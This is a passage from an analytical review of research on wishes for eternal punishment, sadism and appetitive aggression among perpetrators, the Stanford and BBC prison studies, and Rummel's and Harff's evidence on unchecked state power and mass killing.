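*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* accepts that Christianity and Islam reserve this judgment for God, and that most believers would consider a man-made hell blasphemous. Its writers know of no serious theologian who has proposed one. Believers have reason to hold back because they cannot know who is damned, since a sinner may repent before he dies. They also have less need to punish the guilty themselves if God will do it anyway. Kristin Laurin and colleagues found some support for this in experiments published in 2012. Believers who were reminded of a powerful God who intervenes in the world were less willing to give up money to punish a cheat.

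Belief in hell may still affect how people treat outsiders. Reece et al. (2023), in *Eternal outgroups*, found some evidence that beliefs about the afterlife help explain why Americans who are more religious are more prejudiced against groups that threaten their values. But they also found that some afterlife beliefs predict less anxiety about death, which in turn predicts less prejudice.

The restraint has never prevented religious cruelty altogether. Aquinas defended the execution of heretics by comparing them with forgers, whom rulers already put to death for the lesser crime of corrupting money. An inquisitor who agreed could believe he was protecting other souls while leaving damnation to God. Islamic tradition has a more specific rule, in a saying of the Prophet Muhammad that only God may punish with fire. When Islamic State burned a captured Jordanian pilot alive in 2015, many Muslims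 quoted the saying in protest. The group replied that it was retaliating in kind for air strikes.

Secular people also have retributive wishes, and they have no God to leave the judgment to. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Nicolas Baumard and Pascal Boyer think that moral intuitions about punishment evolved first and that religions built on them. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* by describing his fantasy of keeping Hitler alive, paralysed and in endless pain. He would never act on it, for moral and scientific reasons, but people who do not share those reasons might need some other restraint.

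### A survey about creating hell

Christianity Today (2021) reports a Pew survey in which 53 percent of Americans said that people in hell suffer physically and psychologically. Believing that hell exists is different from wanting it to exist. David Althaus and his co-authors tried to measure whether people want hell to exist in a survey for *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. They surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and based their results on the 1,084 whose answers met their standards.

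Participants rated three statements from 1 to 7. One was that "if hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing", people should create it "to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". Another was that the world should have a system "that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever". The third was that the participant would create such a system if he could.

Many people answered inconsistently, so Althaus and his co-authors counted only those who rated a statement at 5 or above, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 percent of all people deserved unbearable pain forever.

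| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Agreement with the item about creating hell correlated weakly (0.25) with a questionnaire measure of sadism. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation (0.25² ≈ 0.06), so most people who agreed may not have been unusually sadistic. The correlations with several items about fanaticism were somewhat stronger, from 0.26 to 0.37. However, agreeing with any of those items counted as more fanatical, and some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, which would inflate these correlations.

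The researchers excluded almost two-thirds of the participants for failing attention checks, admitting to dishonest answers, giving an impossible age, or saying that the shares of people who deserve very happy lives and eternal pain added up to more than 110 percent. In Pakistan, only 13 percent remained after these exclusions. Excluding so many people is less worrying because the share who passed all three tests changed little when the researchers included everyone.

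Random clicking would not easily produce these results either. Someone who answered at random would pass all three tests about 4 percent of the time (3/7 × 1/11, since the question about duration had 11 options and almost any position on the percentage slider counts). But careless people don't always click at random, and those who tend to agree and choose extreme answers would pass much more often.

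The comparison between countries is much less reliable. The researchers recruited the British and most of the American participants through one website and those in the other four countries through another. Translation may also have changed the meaning of some questions. None of the samples was representative. On the first website, 39 percent of Americans said they were atheists or agnostics. Among Americans on the second, the share was about 14 percent, which is closer to the national figure.

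Some answers were inconsistent. In Pakistan, 51 percent agreed that people should create hell, but only 25 percent both agreed and chose "Forever" for the duration, although the statement had already specified eternal suffering. Some respondents may have wanted the threat of hell as a deterrent without wanting anyone to stay there. The 1 percent threshold is also less strict than it sounds. One percent of humanity is about 80 million people, but if the slider moved in whole percentages, someone who had only a few thousand torturers and murderers in mind had to choose between 0 and 1 percent.

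The greatest weakness of these surveys is that the answers have no consequences. Althaus and colleagues suspect that many people read the questions as asking only whether they disapprove of evil. They reply that powerful technology might one day make such a wish almost as easy to carry out as to state. Even so, people's general opinions about punishment can differ from what they choose in a particular case. Carlsmith and colleagues found that students who favoured punishing to prevent crime still chose sentences based on what the offender deserved. A better survey would describe one wrongdoer, let people decide when his pain should stop, and ask them again after telling them what his first year of pain had been like.

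## How common is cruelty for its own sake?

A survey that asks about punishing the wicked for ever can miss sadists, who may not care whether their victims are wicked. Historians cannot easily count sadists either, because the sources describe what perpetrators did much more reliably than what they felt. Even cruelty beyond what a task needs does not prove sadism, because the perpetrator may want to terrorise other people, prove his loyalty or punish someone.

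### Violence with no apparent use

Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who survived Auschwitz, wrote about cruelty for its own sake in "Useless Violence", an essay in *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986). He accepted that much violence has a purpose, however hateful, and asked about suffering that seemed to gain the Nazis nothing. They took two dying women in their nineties from the infirmary of the Fossoli transit camp in Italy and put them on Levi's train, when they could have left them to die in bed. New prisoners at Auschwitz received no spoon and had to lap up their soup like dogs until they could buy one with bread. After the Germans fled, the survivors found thousands of new plastic spoons in the camp's stores, and tens of thousands of others from deportees' luggage. Levi concluded that the Nazis had withheld spoons to humiliate the prisoners, not out of thrift.

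Sadism is a poor explanation for the missing spoons, because the officials responsible for supplies rarely watched prisoners eat. Either a policy of humiliation or an official's thoughtlessness would explain them. Levi ended the essay with Stangl's reply to Sereny that the cruelty conditioned the men who had to do the killing. Levi thought this was the only purpose of what he called useless violence.

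In a 2013 article, the political scientist Lee Ann Fujii defined extra-lethal violence as face-to-face physical acts that break shared norms about how to treat the living and the dead. Her book *Show Time* (2021) compares cases from Bosnia, Rwanda and the United States, including the lynching of George Armwood in Maryland in 1933. A crowd of a thousand or more dragged Armwood from jail, and a youth cut off his ear. The crowd hanged him, then dragged his body through the town and burned it. Fujii explains such acts as performances, in which people take leading or supporting parts and show one another who belongs and who has power. This explains the burning better than sadism does, because a corpse cannot suffer, but the youth who cut off Armwood's ear may still have been sadistic.

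Other explanations apply to other wars. *Analyzing the microfoundations of human violence in the DRC* (Haer, Banholzer and colleagues, 2013) lists several that political scientists have proposed, including intimidation, the destruction of an enemy's support and personal rage. In Sierra Leone, rebels cut off civilians' hands around the 1996 election and told some of them they could no longer vote. The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group in northern Uganda, often made abducted children kill relatives or neighbours, according to *Social Status and the Desire to Resort to Violence* (Crombach, Weierstall and colleagues, 2013). A child who had done this would have found it hard to go home, so the commanders had a reason for the cruelty whether or not they enjoyed it.

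### Asking fighters whether they enjoyed it

Since the acts are ambiguous, Thomas Elbert, Roland Weierstall and fellow psychologists at the University of Konstanz asked perpetrators directly. They study appetitive aggression, violence that the perpetrator finds rewarding in itself. *The Appetitive Aggression Scale* (Weierstall and Elbert, 2011) introduced a 15-item questionnaire, usually read aloud by an interviewer. Respondents rate each item from 0 (disagree) to 4 (agree), so totals run from 0 to 60. The psychologists tested it on 1,632 people from nine groups, including Rwandan prisoners, Colombian and Congolese fighters, German veterans of the Second World War and civilians who had lived through wars.

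The most detailed answers come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For *Combat high or traumatic stress*, Köbach, Schaal and Elbert (2015) interviewed 213 fighters who were leaving armed groups. They gave this questionnaire to the 95 who arrived in early 2013, after the conflict had intensified. Of these, 88 said they had killed someone.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Defeating a strong opponent was more pleasurable than defeating a weak one | 73.7% |
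| Making an opponent really suffer was exciting | 48.4% |
| The desire to kill had taken control of them | 46.3% |
| Seeing the victim's blood made fighting more enjoyable | 29.5% |
| They enjoyed hearing others tell how they had killed | 23.2% |
| They had harmed others just because they wanted to | 9.5% |
| Attacking people had been sexually arousing | 5.3% |

The first statement has little to do with sadism, since a boxer or a chess player might agree with it, so a high total can come mostly from a love of fighting. The second statement is much closer to sadism. Nearly half agreed with it, but fewer than a tenth said they had hurt people for that excitement alone. Most of those who found suffering exciting apparently also had orders or some other aim. Enjoyment may have made their attacks crueller without being the reason for them.

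In Rwanda the same group surveyed 269 prisoners accused or convicted of crimes in the genocide. The researchers' own Scientific American article, *Psychology of War Helps to Explain Atrocities*, reports that more than half of the men and 40 percent of the women said defeating an opponent was more fun when they saw blood. The article gives two incompatible figures for how many men got carried away by violence, so its percentages may be unreliable. Weierstall, Schaal and colleagues (2011) found in *The thrill of being violent as an antidote to posttraumatic stress disorder* that prisoners who reported more types of crime had higher scores.

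In the largest study, *Predictors of posttraumatic stress and appetitive aggression*, Nandi, Crombach and colleagues (2015) interviewed 948 men in Burundi, which had a civil war from 1993 to 2005. On a scale measuring enjoyment of violence, former fighters averaged 28.4 points and serving soldiers 19.8. The number of types of violence a man had committed best predicted his score, ahead of the traumatic events he had been through. With the other factors held constant, a man one standard deviation above average in the number of types committed scored about half a standard deviation higher on enjoyment.

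*Violent Offending Promotes Appetitive Aggression Rather than Posttraumatic Stress* (Köbach, Nandi and colleagues, 2015) repeated the Congolese analysis with 367 Burundian veterans and again found that violence committed was the best predictor. Most of these veterans seem to be the same ones Nandi and colleagues interviewed, so the two Burundian results are not independent.

Women in these armies may enjoy violence as much as men do. *Appetitive Aggression in Women* (Meyer-Parlapanis, Weierstall and colleagues, 2016) compared 15 female Burundian fighters with 15 men who had committed a similar amount of violence. It found no difference between the sexes, and both groups scored well above civilians. But such a small study could have missed a moderate difference, and the Rwandan women did score lower than the men.

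### Does the enjoyment come first?

Violence and enjoyment could be linked because people who like violence commit more of it, or because people who commit it come to like it. Perpetrators mostly describe coming to like it. The researchers write in Scientific American that only child soldiers whom armed groups had taken before puberty sometimes described their first killing in glowing terms, while virtually everyone else found it extremely stressful.

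In 1999, the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Keith Campbell proposed a mechanism for this change. The body counters a strong feeling with an opposite one, much as relief follows fear. With repetition, the original feeling weakens and the opposite one grows, so someone who was sick with horror after his first killing may feel mostly the pleasant after-effect by his tenth. They thought guilt stops most people from reaching this stage.

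Memories of a first killing are weak evidence, because a man has good reason to say that the war changed him. The LRA's abductions are a better test, since the rebels took children more or less at random. Crombach and colleagues interviewed 83 young men in a Ugandan camp for displaced people. The 24 the LRA had armed and given at least the rank of private averaged 26.4 points. The 18 it had abducted but given no rank averaged 15.3, and the 41 it had never held for a full day averaged 13.8.

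Crombach and colleagues suggest that a taste for violence helped boys gain rank. But boys with rank had spent an average of 161 weeks with the rebels, compared with about three for those without, so the comparison cannot separate promotion from experience. Comparing all the abducted boys with those who stayed at home avoids this problem. The 42 abducted boys averaged 21.6, nearly eight points higher. If the abductions really were random, an existing taste for violence can't easily explain that gap. However, the sample is small and leaves out boys who died or never came back.

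Fighters who volunteered do not seem to differ much from abductees in their taste for violence. Haer and colleagues interviewed 95 Congolese former fighters and found that volunteers scored 27.1 on average and abductees 25.2. *Disarming Ex-Combatants' Minds* summarises a larger study of 204 men, in which volunteers did score higher and had also committed more violence. Some people with a taste for violence probably do seek out armed groups, but many abductees acquired that taste too.

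Haer and colleagues also found that the number of fights predicted enjoyment, but years of service did not. Among abductees, those who had been paid for fighting scored about eight points higher than those who had not. Payment may have taught them to enjoy the work, or commanders may have paid the keenest fighters.

Only interviews at two points in time can show whether a taste for violence predicts later violence, or the reverse. *The cycle of violence as a function of PTSD and appetitive aggression* (Nandi, Crombach and colleagues, 2020) reports the Konstanz group's interviews with 468 Burundian soldiers before and after a year's deployment in Somalia. Soldiers who scored higher on appetitive aggression before they left committed more types of violence there, and that violence predicted higher scores when they came back. This suggests that each increases the other. It does not show that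 the taste came before a soldier's first violence, because Burundi's army had taken in no new recruits since the civil war, and these soldiers may already have committed violence before the first interview.

People may acquire a taste for violence by suffering it, as well as by committing it. *Perpetuating the cycle of violence in South African low-income communities* reports that among young men living under constant threat, having been a victim of violence predicted an attraction to it even better than having witnessed it.

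### What the interviews can miss

Interviews with former fighters could produce figures that are too low or too high. Prisoners have reason to hide any pleasure they took in killing, and Haer and colleagues point out that the keenest fighters may never leave their armed groups. But a young man at a demobilisation camp may want to sound fearless, and, as in the survey about hell, people who tend to agree with any statement would get higher scores. Interviewers also told respondents that the questions came from the experiences of other people involved in violence, which may have made agreement seem normal.

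The link between violence and enjoyment could partly reflect frankness, because someone willing to admit to rape or mutilation may also be more willing to admit that he enjoyed it. Weierstall and Elbert checked for dishonest answers in only one group, the 83 young Ugandans. They asked three questions, such as whether the person had ever lied to his or her mother, and found no significant relationship between the answers and the scores. In four groups, the correlation between enjoyment and the number of types of violence ranged from 0.24 to 0.67, so the acts accounted for about 6 to 45 percent of the variation in enjoyment.

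Interviews in war zones show that a taste for violence, or appetitive aggression, is common among people who have fought in brutal civil wars. Elbert's *Lust for violence* calls it a fundamental part of human nature, but the interviews cannot establish that, because nearly everyone interviewed had lived through extreme violence.

### Everyday sadism in the laboratory

In a 2013 study of sadism among people who had never been to war, Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus offered 71 students a choice of four unpleasant jobs. Nineteen chose to kill insects, which had names such as Muffin, by dropping them into a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching noise. Nineteen chose to help the experimenter kill them, 24 chose to clean toilets, and nine chose to put a hand in ice water. A hidden barrier protected the insects. The students who chose to kill had the highest average scores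 on a sadism questionnaire, and among them, those with higher scores reported more pleasure.

More than half of the students chose one of the two jobs that involved killing insects, but this does not mean that half of them were sadists. There were only four jobs to choose from, neither of the other two was pleasant, and someone who hates cleaning toilets might choose the grinder for that reason alone.

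The second experiment is more informative because the target was a person. Students played a game in which they could blast an opponent with noise, and the opponent never retaliated. Several unpleasant personality traits predicted louder blasts when blasting took no extra effort. When students had to do a tedious task before each blast, only those with high sadism scores were more willing to do it. This is close to a terminal motive, since they did tedious work to hurt someone who had done nothing to them.

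Later studies support the basic finding. In 2019 David Chester and colleagues reported eight studies with 2,255 participants. More sadistic people were more aggressive and enjoyed it more, particularly if they thought the victim had suffered, but they felt worse afterwards. In 2021 Stefan Pfattheicher and colleagues gave people a similar grinder and some maggots while they watched a film, without asking them to use it. Of 67 people who watched a very dull film, 12 put at least one maggot in, compared with one of 62 who watched an interesting one. Most of those 12 evidently did it because they were bored. But subjecting people to noise or grinding maggots is far milder than torture, and none of these studies used a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common such cruelty is in the population.

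### Does the role of guard make people cruel?

Philip Zimbardo, a psychologist at Stanford University, said his 1971 experiment showed that a uniform and power over prisoners were enough to make ordinary people cruel. He chose 24 healthy male students, divided them at random into guards and prisoners, and put them in a mock prison in a university basement. Guards woke prisoners at night, stripped them, made them do push-ups and locked some in a cupboard. Zimbardo ended the planned two-week study after six days. He and his colleagues concluded that the guards' aggression came from their role and not from their personalities. If so, an institution would need neither sadists nor much practice to make its staff cruel.

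The historian Thibault Le Texier examined the study's archive and published his findings in English in 2019. He found that many of the guards' rules came from an earlier student project run by David Jaffe, who then acted as warden in Zimbardo's prison. The researchers also gave the guards a daily schedule and told them how to make prisoners feel powerless. In one recording, Jaffe urges a reluctant guard to be tougher, telling him the study requires it. The cruellest guard, Dave Eshelman, later said he had been playing a part based on a prison film and thought he was helping the researchers.

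Zimbardo replied in 2018, when these criticisms first became widely known, that he had forbidden the guards to hit prisoners and that telling them to be tough was mild compared with what real guards are told. He also argued that some guards went well beyond their instructions, for example by making prisoners act out sex. He was right about that, and the coaching does not explain why only about a third of the guards were especially cruel. But this variation is also evidence against his own conclusion, because all the guards had the same role.

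The volunteers may not have been typical either. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two versions of Zimbardo's newspaper advertisement. Men who answered the version that mentioned "prison life" scored higher on aggressiveness and lower on empathy than men who answered the version that mentioned only a psychological study. Random assignment made Zimbardo's guards similar to his prisoners, but not to men in general.

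Haslam and Reicher, who also proposed engaged followership, ran a different prison study with the BBC in December 2001. They divided 15 men into guards and prisoners and let the guards decide, without coaching, how to run the prison. The guards were uncomfortable with their power and never agreed on how to use it. The prisoners united against them and ended the regime on the sixth day. Guards and prisoners then set up a commune, but it soon began to fail, and some of the men planned to take over and impose a much harsher order. The researchers stopped the study on the eighth day.

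Zimbardo objected that the men knew they would appear on national television, which could easily have made the guards gentler. This is a serious weakness, and because the 15 men formed a single group, they count as only one case. Even so, the BBC study shows that the role of guard does not reliably produce cruelty. Together, the two studies suggest that the role matters less than whether someone in authority presents harshness as part of a worthwhile project and whether the group is willing to take it up.

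### Where sadists fit in

Some perpetrators are sadists from the start, but there is no good estimate of how many. The closest available figure may be the 9.5 percent of Congolese fighters who said they had harmed people just because they wanted to. That probably includes some who came to enjoy it during war. Killing on the scale of the Rwandan genocide clearly required many people who were not sadists from the start.

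Even a few sadists can do a great deal of harm if an institution gives them power over victims. Levi wrote that few of the prisoners who sought privileged posts in the camps were sadists, but that those few were greatly feared because their posts let them hurt the people below them. The SS also gave a special unit to Oskar Dirlewanger, who had been in prison for sexually abusing a girl, and filled it partly with convicted criminals. In August 1944 his men helped murder tens of thousands of civilians in Warsaw. For the same reason, a sadistic dictator would matter far more than the rarity of sadists suggests.

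Institutions do not always favour sadists, however. Rejali found that organisations that torture usually avoid them, and the Argentine secret police attracted officers whose careers had stalled. In October 1942 Himmler ruled that SS men who killed Jews without orders should go unpunished if their motives were political, but face a court if their motives were selfish, sadistic or sexual. The next year an SS court sentenced an officer, Max Täubner, to ten years in prison. The court condemned the cruelty he had allowed and the photographs he had taken, but not the murder of Jews as such. Himmler pardoned him in early 1945. The SS evidently tolerated sadism when it was useful, but not when it threatened discipline.

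The evidence that people learn to enjoy cruelty is stronger than the evidence about selection, mainly because of the Ugandan abductions and the soldiers in Somalia. Learning would also help explain the extreme cruelty of massacres. Dutton (2005) argues that stable personality traits explain this cruelty poorly, and that theories about the situation explain why people turn to violence better than they explain how far they go. If enjoyment grows with practice, an army could start with few sadists and have many after a year of massacres. Köbach and colleagues found that mutilating someone predicted a Congolese fighter's score better than any other single act. This fits the learning account, but men who already enjoyed violence might also have been the most likely to mutilate.

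Once people have come to enjoy violence, that enjoyment can become a reason to commit more of it. When the Konstanz researchers returned to Goma six months after one round of interviews, they learned that many of the high scorers had rejoined armed groups, where they were often hungry and ill. The men who had stayed felt isolated among civilians, so comradeship and lack of work may explain some of these decisions. But one man who had stayed told the researchers that he missed the power and had sometimes killed people for fun.

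## Do states grow crueller when no one can check them?

A fighter can kill people for fun only where nobody will stop him. R. J. Rummel, the political scientist who coined the term democide, argued more broadly that the less rulers have to answer to the people they might murder, the more likely they are to kill them. He summarized this as "absolute power kills absolutely". If he is right, step 4 of the argument from precedent matters even more than the motives in step 1, because the number of people a government kills would depend mostly on the restraints on it.

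### Rummel's test

Rummel counted 432 state regimes between 1900 and 1987, treating each major change in the system of government as a new regime, so Germany's monarchy, the Weimar Republic and Hitler's rule count as three. He found evidence of democide by 141 of the 432. Those 141 regimes, together with rebel groups and other bodies that acted like states, killed almost 170 million people.

To test his claim, Rummel, in *Democracy, Power, And Democide*, used 214 of these regimes: all 141 that had killed and 73 of the 291 that had not. He gave each one a score from 0 to 9 for democracy and another from 0 to 9 for totalitarianism, meaning how far the government controlled the rest of society, including religion, culture and the economy. He then combined them:

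power = totalitarian score + (9 − democracy score)

A full democracy that leaves society alone scores 0 + (9 − 9) = 0, and a totalitarian state without real elections scores 9 + (9 − 0) = 18. A king who allowed no elections but interfered little with mosques and businesses might score 2 + (9 − 0) = 11.

Rummel found a correlation of .55 between this measure and how many of its own people a regime killed, which accounts for about 30 percent of the variation. He put the deaths on a logarithmic scale, so the step from 1,000 to 10,000 counts as much as the step from 1 million to 10 million. The relationship became steeper towards the totalitarian end.

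Rummel also measured how centralised and dictatorial each government was, based mainly on work by the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr. Saudi Arabia could score higher on this second measure than the Soviet Union, because the Saudi king faced no legislature, while Soviet leaders in the 1970s had to deal with the politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. This measure predicted killing less well. In these data, mass murder was associated more with a government's control over the whole of society than with the absence of formal checks on its ruler, which is a narrower claim than the slogan makes.

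Killing abroad followed a different pattern, which Rummel's measure of power did not predict. The regimes that did most of it were large, powerful and involved in deadly wars, and some were democracies. Rummel's explanation is that even a democracy can contain "islands" of absolute power in wartime, when secrecy and official lies free the armed forces from control. His example is Britain's bombing of German workers' homes, which Bomber Command publicly described as military targets. This is partly convincing, but if every massacre by a democracy is treated as evidence of a hidden island of absolute power, none can count against the theory. A simpler explanation is that the Germans being bombed could not vote in British elections.

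### Are his numbers reliable?

The political scientist Barbara Harff, who compiled her own list of genocides, objected that Rummel nearly always chose death tolls close to the highest guesses. Rummel later raised his total to 262 million, after increasing his figure for colonial deaths and deciding that China's government had intended the famine of the Great Leap Forward.

High estimates do less damage to his conclusion than one might expect. If Rummel had doubled every death toll, the correlation would hardly have changed, because doubling adds the same amount to every figure on a logarithmic scale. His ranking also survives the uncertainty in his own sources. For domestic killing, his highest total for democracies is below his lowest for authoritarian regimes, and his highest for authoritarian regimes is below his lowest for totalitarian ones. The estimates would mislead only if he had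 exaggerated more for some types of regime than for others. (Harff also wrote that she knew of no test of the thesis in his work, which overlooks the one described here.)

More worryingly, Rummel's measure of power may not be independent of the killing. Someone who knows that a government murdered millions is likely to score it as more totalitarian because of that. Rummel also compared each regime's score with all the killing over its lifetime, so some of the power may have come from the killing. Stalin, for example, controlled Soviet society more completely in 1939 than in 1929 partly because he had terrorised it.

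Hill (2013), in *The Concept of Personal Integrity Rights in Empirical Research*, makes a similar complaint about research on why governments torture and kill, arguing that some of its results are partly true by definition. For instance, a government that murders opposition politicians cannot hold free elections, so it will get a low score for democracy whatever caused the murders. One remedy is to measure how democratic the government is before the killing begins.

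### Harff's six risk factors

In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, a study commissioned by the CIA, Harff (2003) examined 126 civil wars and government collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or politicide. She compared the countries one year before the killing started and found six factors that helped distinguish the 35 from the rest.

| Risk factor | Odds ratio | Probability of genocide or politicide with this factor alone |
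|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 3.50 | .090 |
| Earlier genocide or politicide since 1955 | 3.39 | .090 |
| Little foreign trade | 2.58 | .070 |
| Rulers mostly from an ethnic minority | 2.56 | .069 |
| Exclusionary ideology | 2.55 | .069 |
| Severe upheaval in the previous 15 years | 1.70 | .047 |

She defines an exclusionary ideology as a belief system with an overriding purpose that justifies persecuting or eliminating certain kinds of people. An odds ratio is the number by which a factor multiplies the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A country in crisis with none of the six factors has a probability of .028, so its odds are 0.028 ÷ 0.972, or about 0.029. Autocracy multiplies those odds by 3.5 to give 0.10, which is a probability of about .09. With all six factors, the odds rise to nearly 10 to 1 and the probability to .90, with an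 uncertainty range of .66 to .98.

An unchecked government is about three times as dangerous as a checked one in an otherwise similar crisis, but autocracy alone leaves the risk below one in ten. Autocracy adds more risk when other factors are present. In a country with severe past upheaval and little trade, the probability is .11 if the government is at least partly democratic and .30 if it is an autocracy.

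These figures apply only to countries already in crisis, which helps explain a case that Harff raises against Rummel. Saudi Arabia is one of the most authoritarian states in the world, and she classes its ideology as exclusionary, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. It had no civil war or collapse of government in the period she studied, and nearly all the genocides and politicides on her list took place during or soon after such upheavals. An autocrat who feels secure seems to have much less reason to kill on a large scale. Harff concludes that power is "a permissive condition, not a root cause", which fits her evidence better than Rummel's slogan does.

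### Half the alarms were false

Harff's model classified 74 percent of the genocides and politicides correctly and 73 percent of the other cases. This accuracy is less useful for prediction than it sounds.

| | Genocide or politicide followed | It did not follow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gave a warning | 26 | 25 | 51 |
| Model gave no warning | 9 | 66 | 75 |
| Total | 35 | 91 | 126 |

Of the 51 warnings, 25 were false. Mass killing followed in 28 percent of all 126 crises, compared with 51 percent of those with a warning and 12 percent of those without one. The warnings were therefore informative, but Harff tested the model on the same cases she had used to build it, so it would probably do worse with new ones.

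Some false alarms may have been near misses. The model gave a warning for Indonesia in 1997, and Harff thinks renewed mass killing in East Timor two years later was averted only because other countries intervened. The nine cases it missed include Chile in 1973 and the Philippines in 1972. Both counted as democracies because she used the previous year's data, but before the killing began, Augusto Pinochet had overthrown Chile's elected government and Ferdinand Marcos had declared martial law in the Philippines. These two failures support the idea that checks matter, since both rulers removed the checks first, but they also suggest that a year's warning may not always be possible.

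Sri Lanka is a harder case for Rummel. By the middle of 1989 a Marxist movement called the JVP was close to defeating the elected government, which then gave the army a free hand. Death squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people, many of them young men from poor villages where the JVP had support. By January 1990 they had destroyed the movement's leadership, and the killings stopped. The government faced elections throughout, so the change in the threat from the JVP explains the timing of the killings much better than a change in the checks on the government. Harff notes that this agrees with a 2004 study by Benjamin Valentino and two colleagues, which found that mass killing is most likely in civil wars when a regime faces a major armed challenge.

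### Is there more murder in the middle?

Genocides are rare, but many governments torture and kill people on a smaller scale every year, which gives researchers far more cases to compare. In *Repression of Human Rights to Personal Integrity in the 1980s*, Poe and Tate studied 153 countries and found that democracy greatly reduced repression and war greatly increased it.

In 1995 the sociologist Helen Fein suggested that there was "more murder in the middle", meaning that governments that mix democratic and autocratic institutions are the most repressive. One possible reason is that a half-open system lets opponents organise but gives them little chance of winning peacefully, so the rulers feel threatened and the opponents have reason to fight. *When do democracies repress less* (2021) cites later research that supported Fein, but also several studies that found a threshold instead of a peak.

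In the best known of these studies, *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights* (2004), Davenport and Armstrong used data for 1976 to 1996. They found that differences in democracy had no effect on repression below about 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and that above that level repression fell roughly in proportion to increases in democracy. A country that moved from 2 to 6 would have gained much more political competition without becoming less repressive. Political Violence at a Glance's *Does Democracy Constrain Rulers or Pacify Dissidents?* (2015) gives the example of Morocco, where a constitutional referendum and elections in 2011 did not open up the political system enough to reduce repression.

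More than 100 studies had failed to settle whether violence is more common in regimes that are neither full autocracies nor full democracies. Jones and Lupu (2018), in *Is There More Violence in the Middle?*, argue that this was because most of the studies assumed the shape of the relationship in advance and defined "the middle" arbitrarily. They instead used a machine-learning method to estimate the shape from the data. They found the most consistent evidence that minor civil conflicts are more common in these regimes, and no evidence that repression is.

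The evidence therefore supports the threshold better than the peak. Moving towards democracy can still be dangerous, even if staying halfway is no worse than autocracy. Davenport's *The Promise of Democratic Pacification* compared 137 countries over the same two decades and found that democracy reduced repression while democratisation tended to increase it. Harff says that failed attempts to democratise contributed directly to the mass killings in Rwanda and Burundi.

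### Dictators who share power

Research on dictatorships gives a reason to think that checks weaker than full democracy can still limit repression, although the threshold finding seems to imply otherwise. Some dictators have to share power with a party or a group of officers who could overrule or remove them, while others take nearly all of it for themselves. In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020) measured how far each leader had concentrated power, and concluded that repression grew as power became more personal. Møller and Skaaning likewise report that scholars generally expect autocracies with a single ruling party to repress less than other autocracies. Even if such a party does not value liberty, its senior members may want protection from their own leader.

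One-man rule has also become more common. Its share of dictatorships had nearly doubled to 40 percent by 2010, according to CNAS (2021), an American think tank.

Repression may cause personal rule as well as result from it. Stalin became unchallengeable partly by having most of the party's Central Committee arrested during the Great Purge. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a paper that models dictatorship mathematically, describes a similar spiral in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. A ruler who has killed and jailed his rivals has more to fear if he loses office, so he promotes people more for loyalty than for competence, and nobody near him can prevent a disaster. The paper's examples include the Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivisation of farming. If this is right, unchecked power can increase suffering even when the ruler's wish to harm people stays the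 same.

### Settler democracies

The studies so far treat democracy as a protection, but the sociologist Michael Mann argues in *The Dark Side of Democracy* that it has also been a source of danger. When "the people" are supposed to rule, a majority that defines the people by its own ethnicity may expel or kill everyone else. Mann thinks that stable democracies are the least likely to do this, and that countries just beginning to democratise are more dangerous than stable autocracies. But he adds that many of today's stable democracies had already removed or absorbed their minorities. The most direct link he found between democracy and mass murder was in settler colonies, where the killing was worse the more the settlers governed themselves.

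The main example in Mann's *Democracy and Ethnic War* (2000) is California. Spanish missionaries estimated the native population at 310,000 in 1769, and it had fallen by half when the gold rush began in 1848. By 1860, after 12 years of mass settlement by Americans, it was 31,000. The settlers elected their own government, and the state legislature raised $1.1 million to pay militias that hunted native people. Over the whole period, disease caused about 60 percent of the deaths, hunger about 30 percent, and deliberate killing about 10 percent, though the share from killing was higher after 1850. The Spanish missions had also caused many deaths by crowding and underfeeding people. Even so, Mann finds that the Crown and the churches, neither of which answered to voters, usually treated native people less murderously than the settlers did.

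Mann says that Rummel's statistics are plausible only because they leave out most colonial killing. This is a little unfair, since Rummel's main data begin in 1900. The complaint is stronger as a demand for consistency. Rummel included deaths from reckless indifference in the totals for communist governments, and the same rule would add many of California's deaths from hunger and disease to the total for democracies. Mann suggests that democracies might even appear more genocidal than autocracies if each native nation that settlers destroyed were counted as a separate case, but he regards that result as a statistical artefact too.

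In *Murderous moves or fair measures?*, a review of Mann's book, Rubinstein replies that genuine democracies are largely immune to the worst ethnic violence. Arguing that California was hardly a genuine democracy, since native people could not vote or legally testify against white defendants, would again make the claim true by definition. Mann has the same difficulty, because he says that a regime engaged in murderous cleansing is never democratic. It is more useful to ask who could have restrained the settlers. Californian voters could remove their governor, but few of them wanted to for the sake of the people he was helping to kill. Sen's argument about famine has the same gap where voters don't want to protect the victims. The Spanish Crown, by contrast, was an outside power whose interests differed from the settlers'.

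Outside authorities could also be the killers. Mann describes settlers in German South West Africa, now Namibia, who demanded the extermination of the Herero people while the colonial governor was more moderate. But the 1904 order to shoot any Herero the troops found came from General Lothar von Trotha, whom the Kaiser had sent to take command and who did not depend on the settlers' votes.

### Three meanings of power

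Much of the disagreement arises because people use "power" to mean three different things. A ruler may have no domestic court, legislature, party or electorate that can stop him. A government may control society, including its farms, newspapers and churches. Or the perpetrators may be so much stronger than their victims that the victims cannot fight back, escape or find a protector. A state can have one of these kinds of power without the others, as in Saudi Arabia and gold-rush California.

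| Study | Power it measured | Harm it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Rummel | Mainly control over society, combined with lack of democracy | How many of its own people a regime killed |
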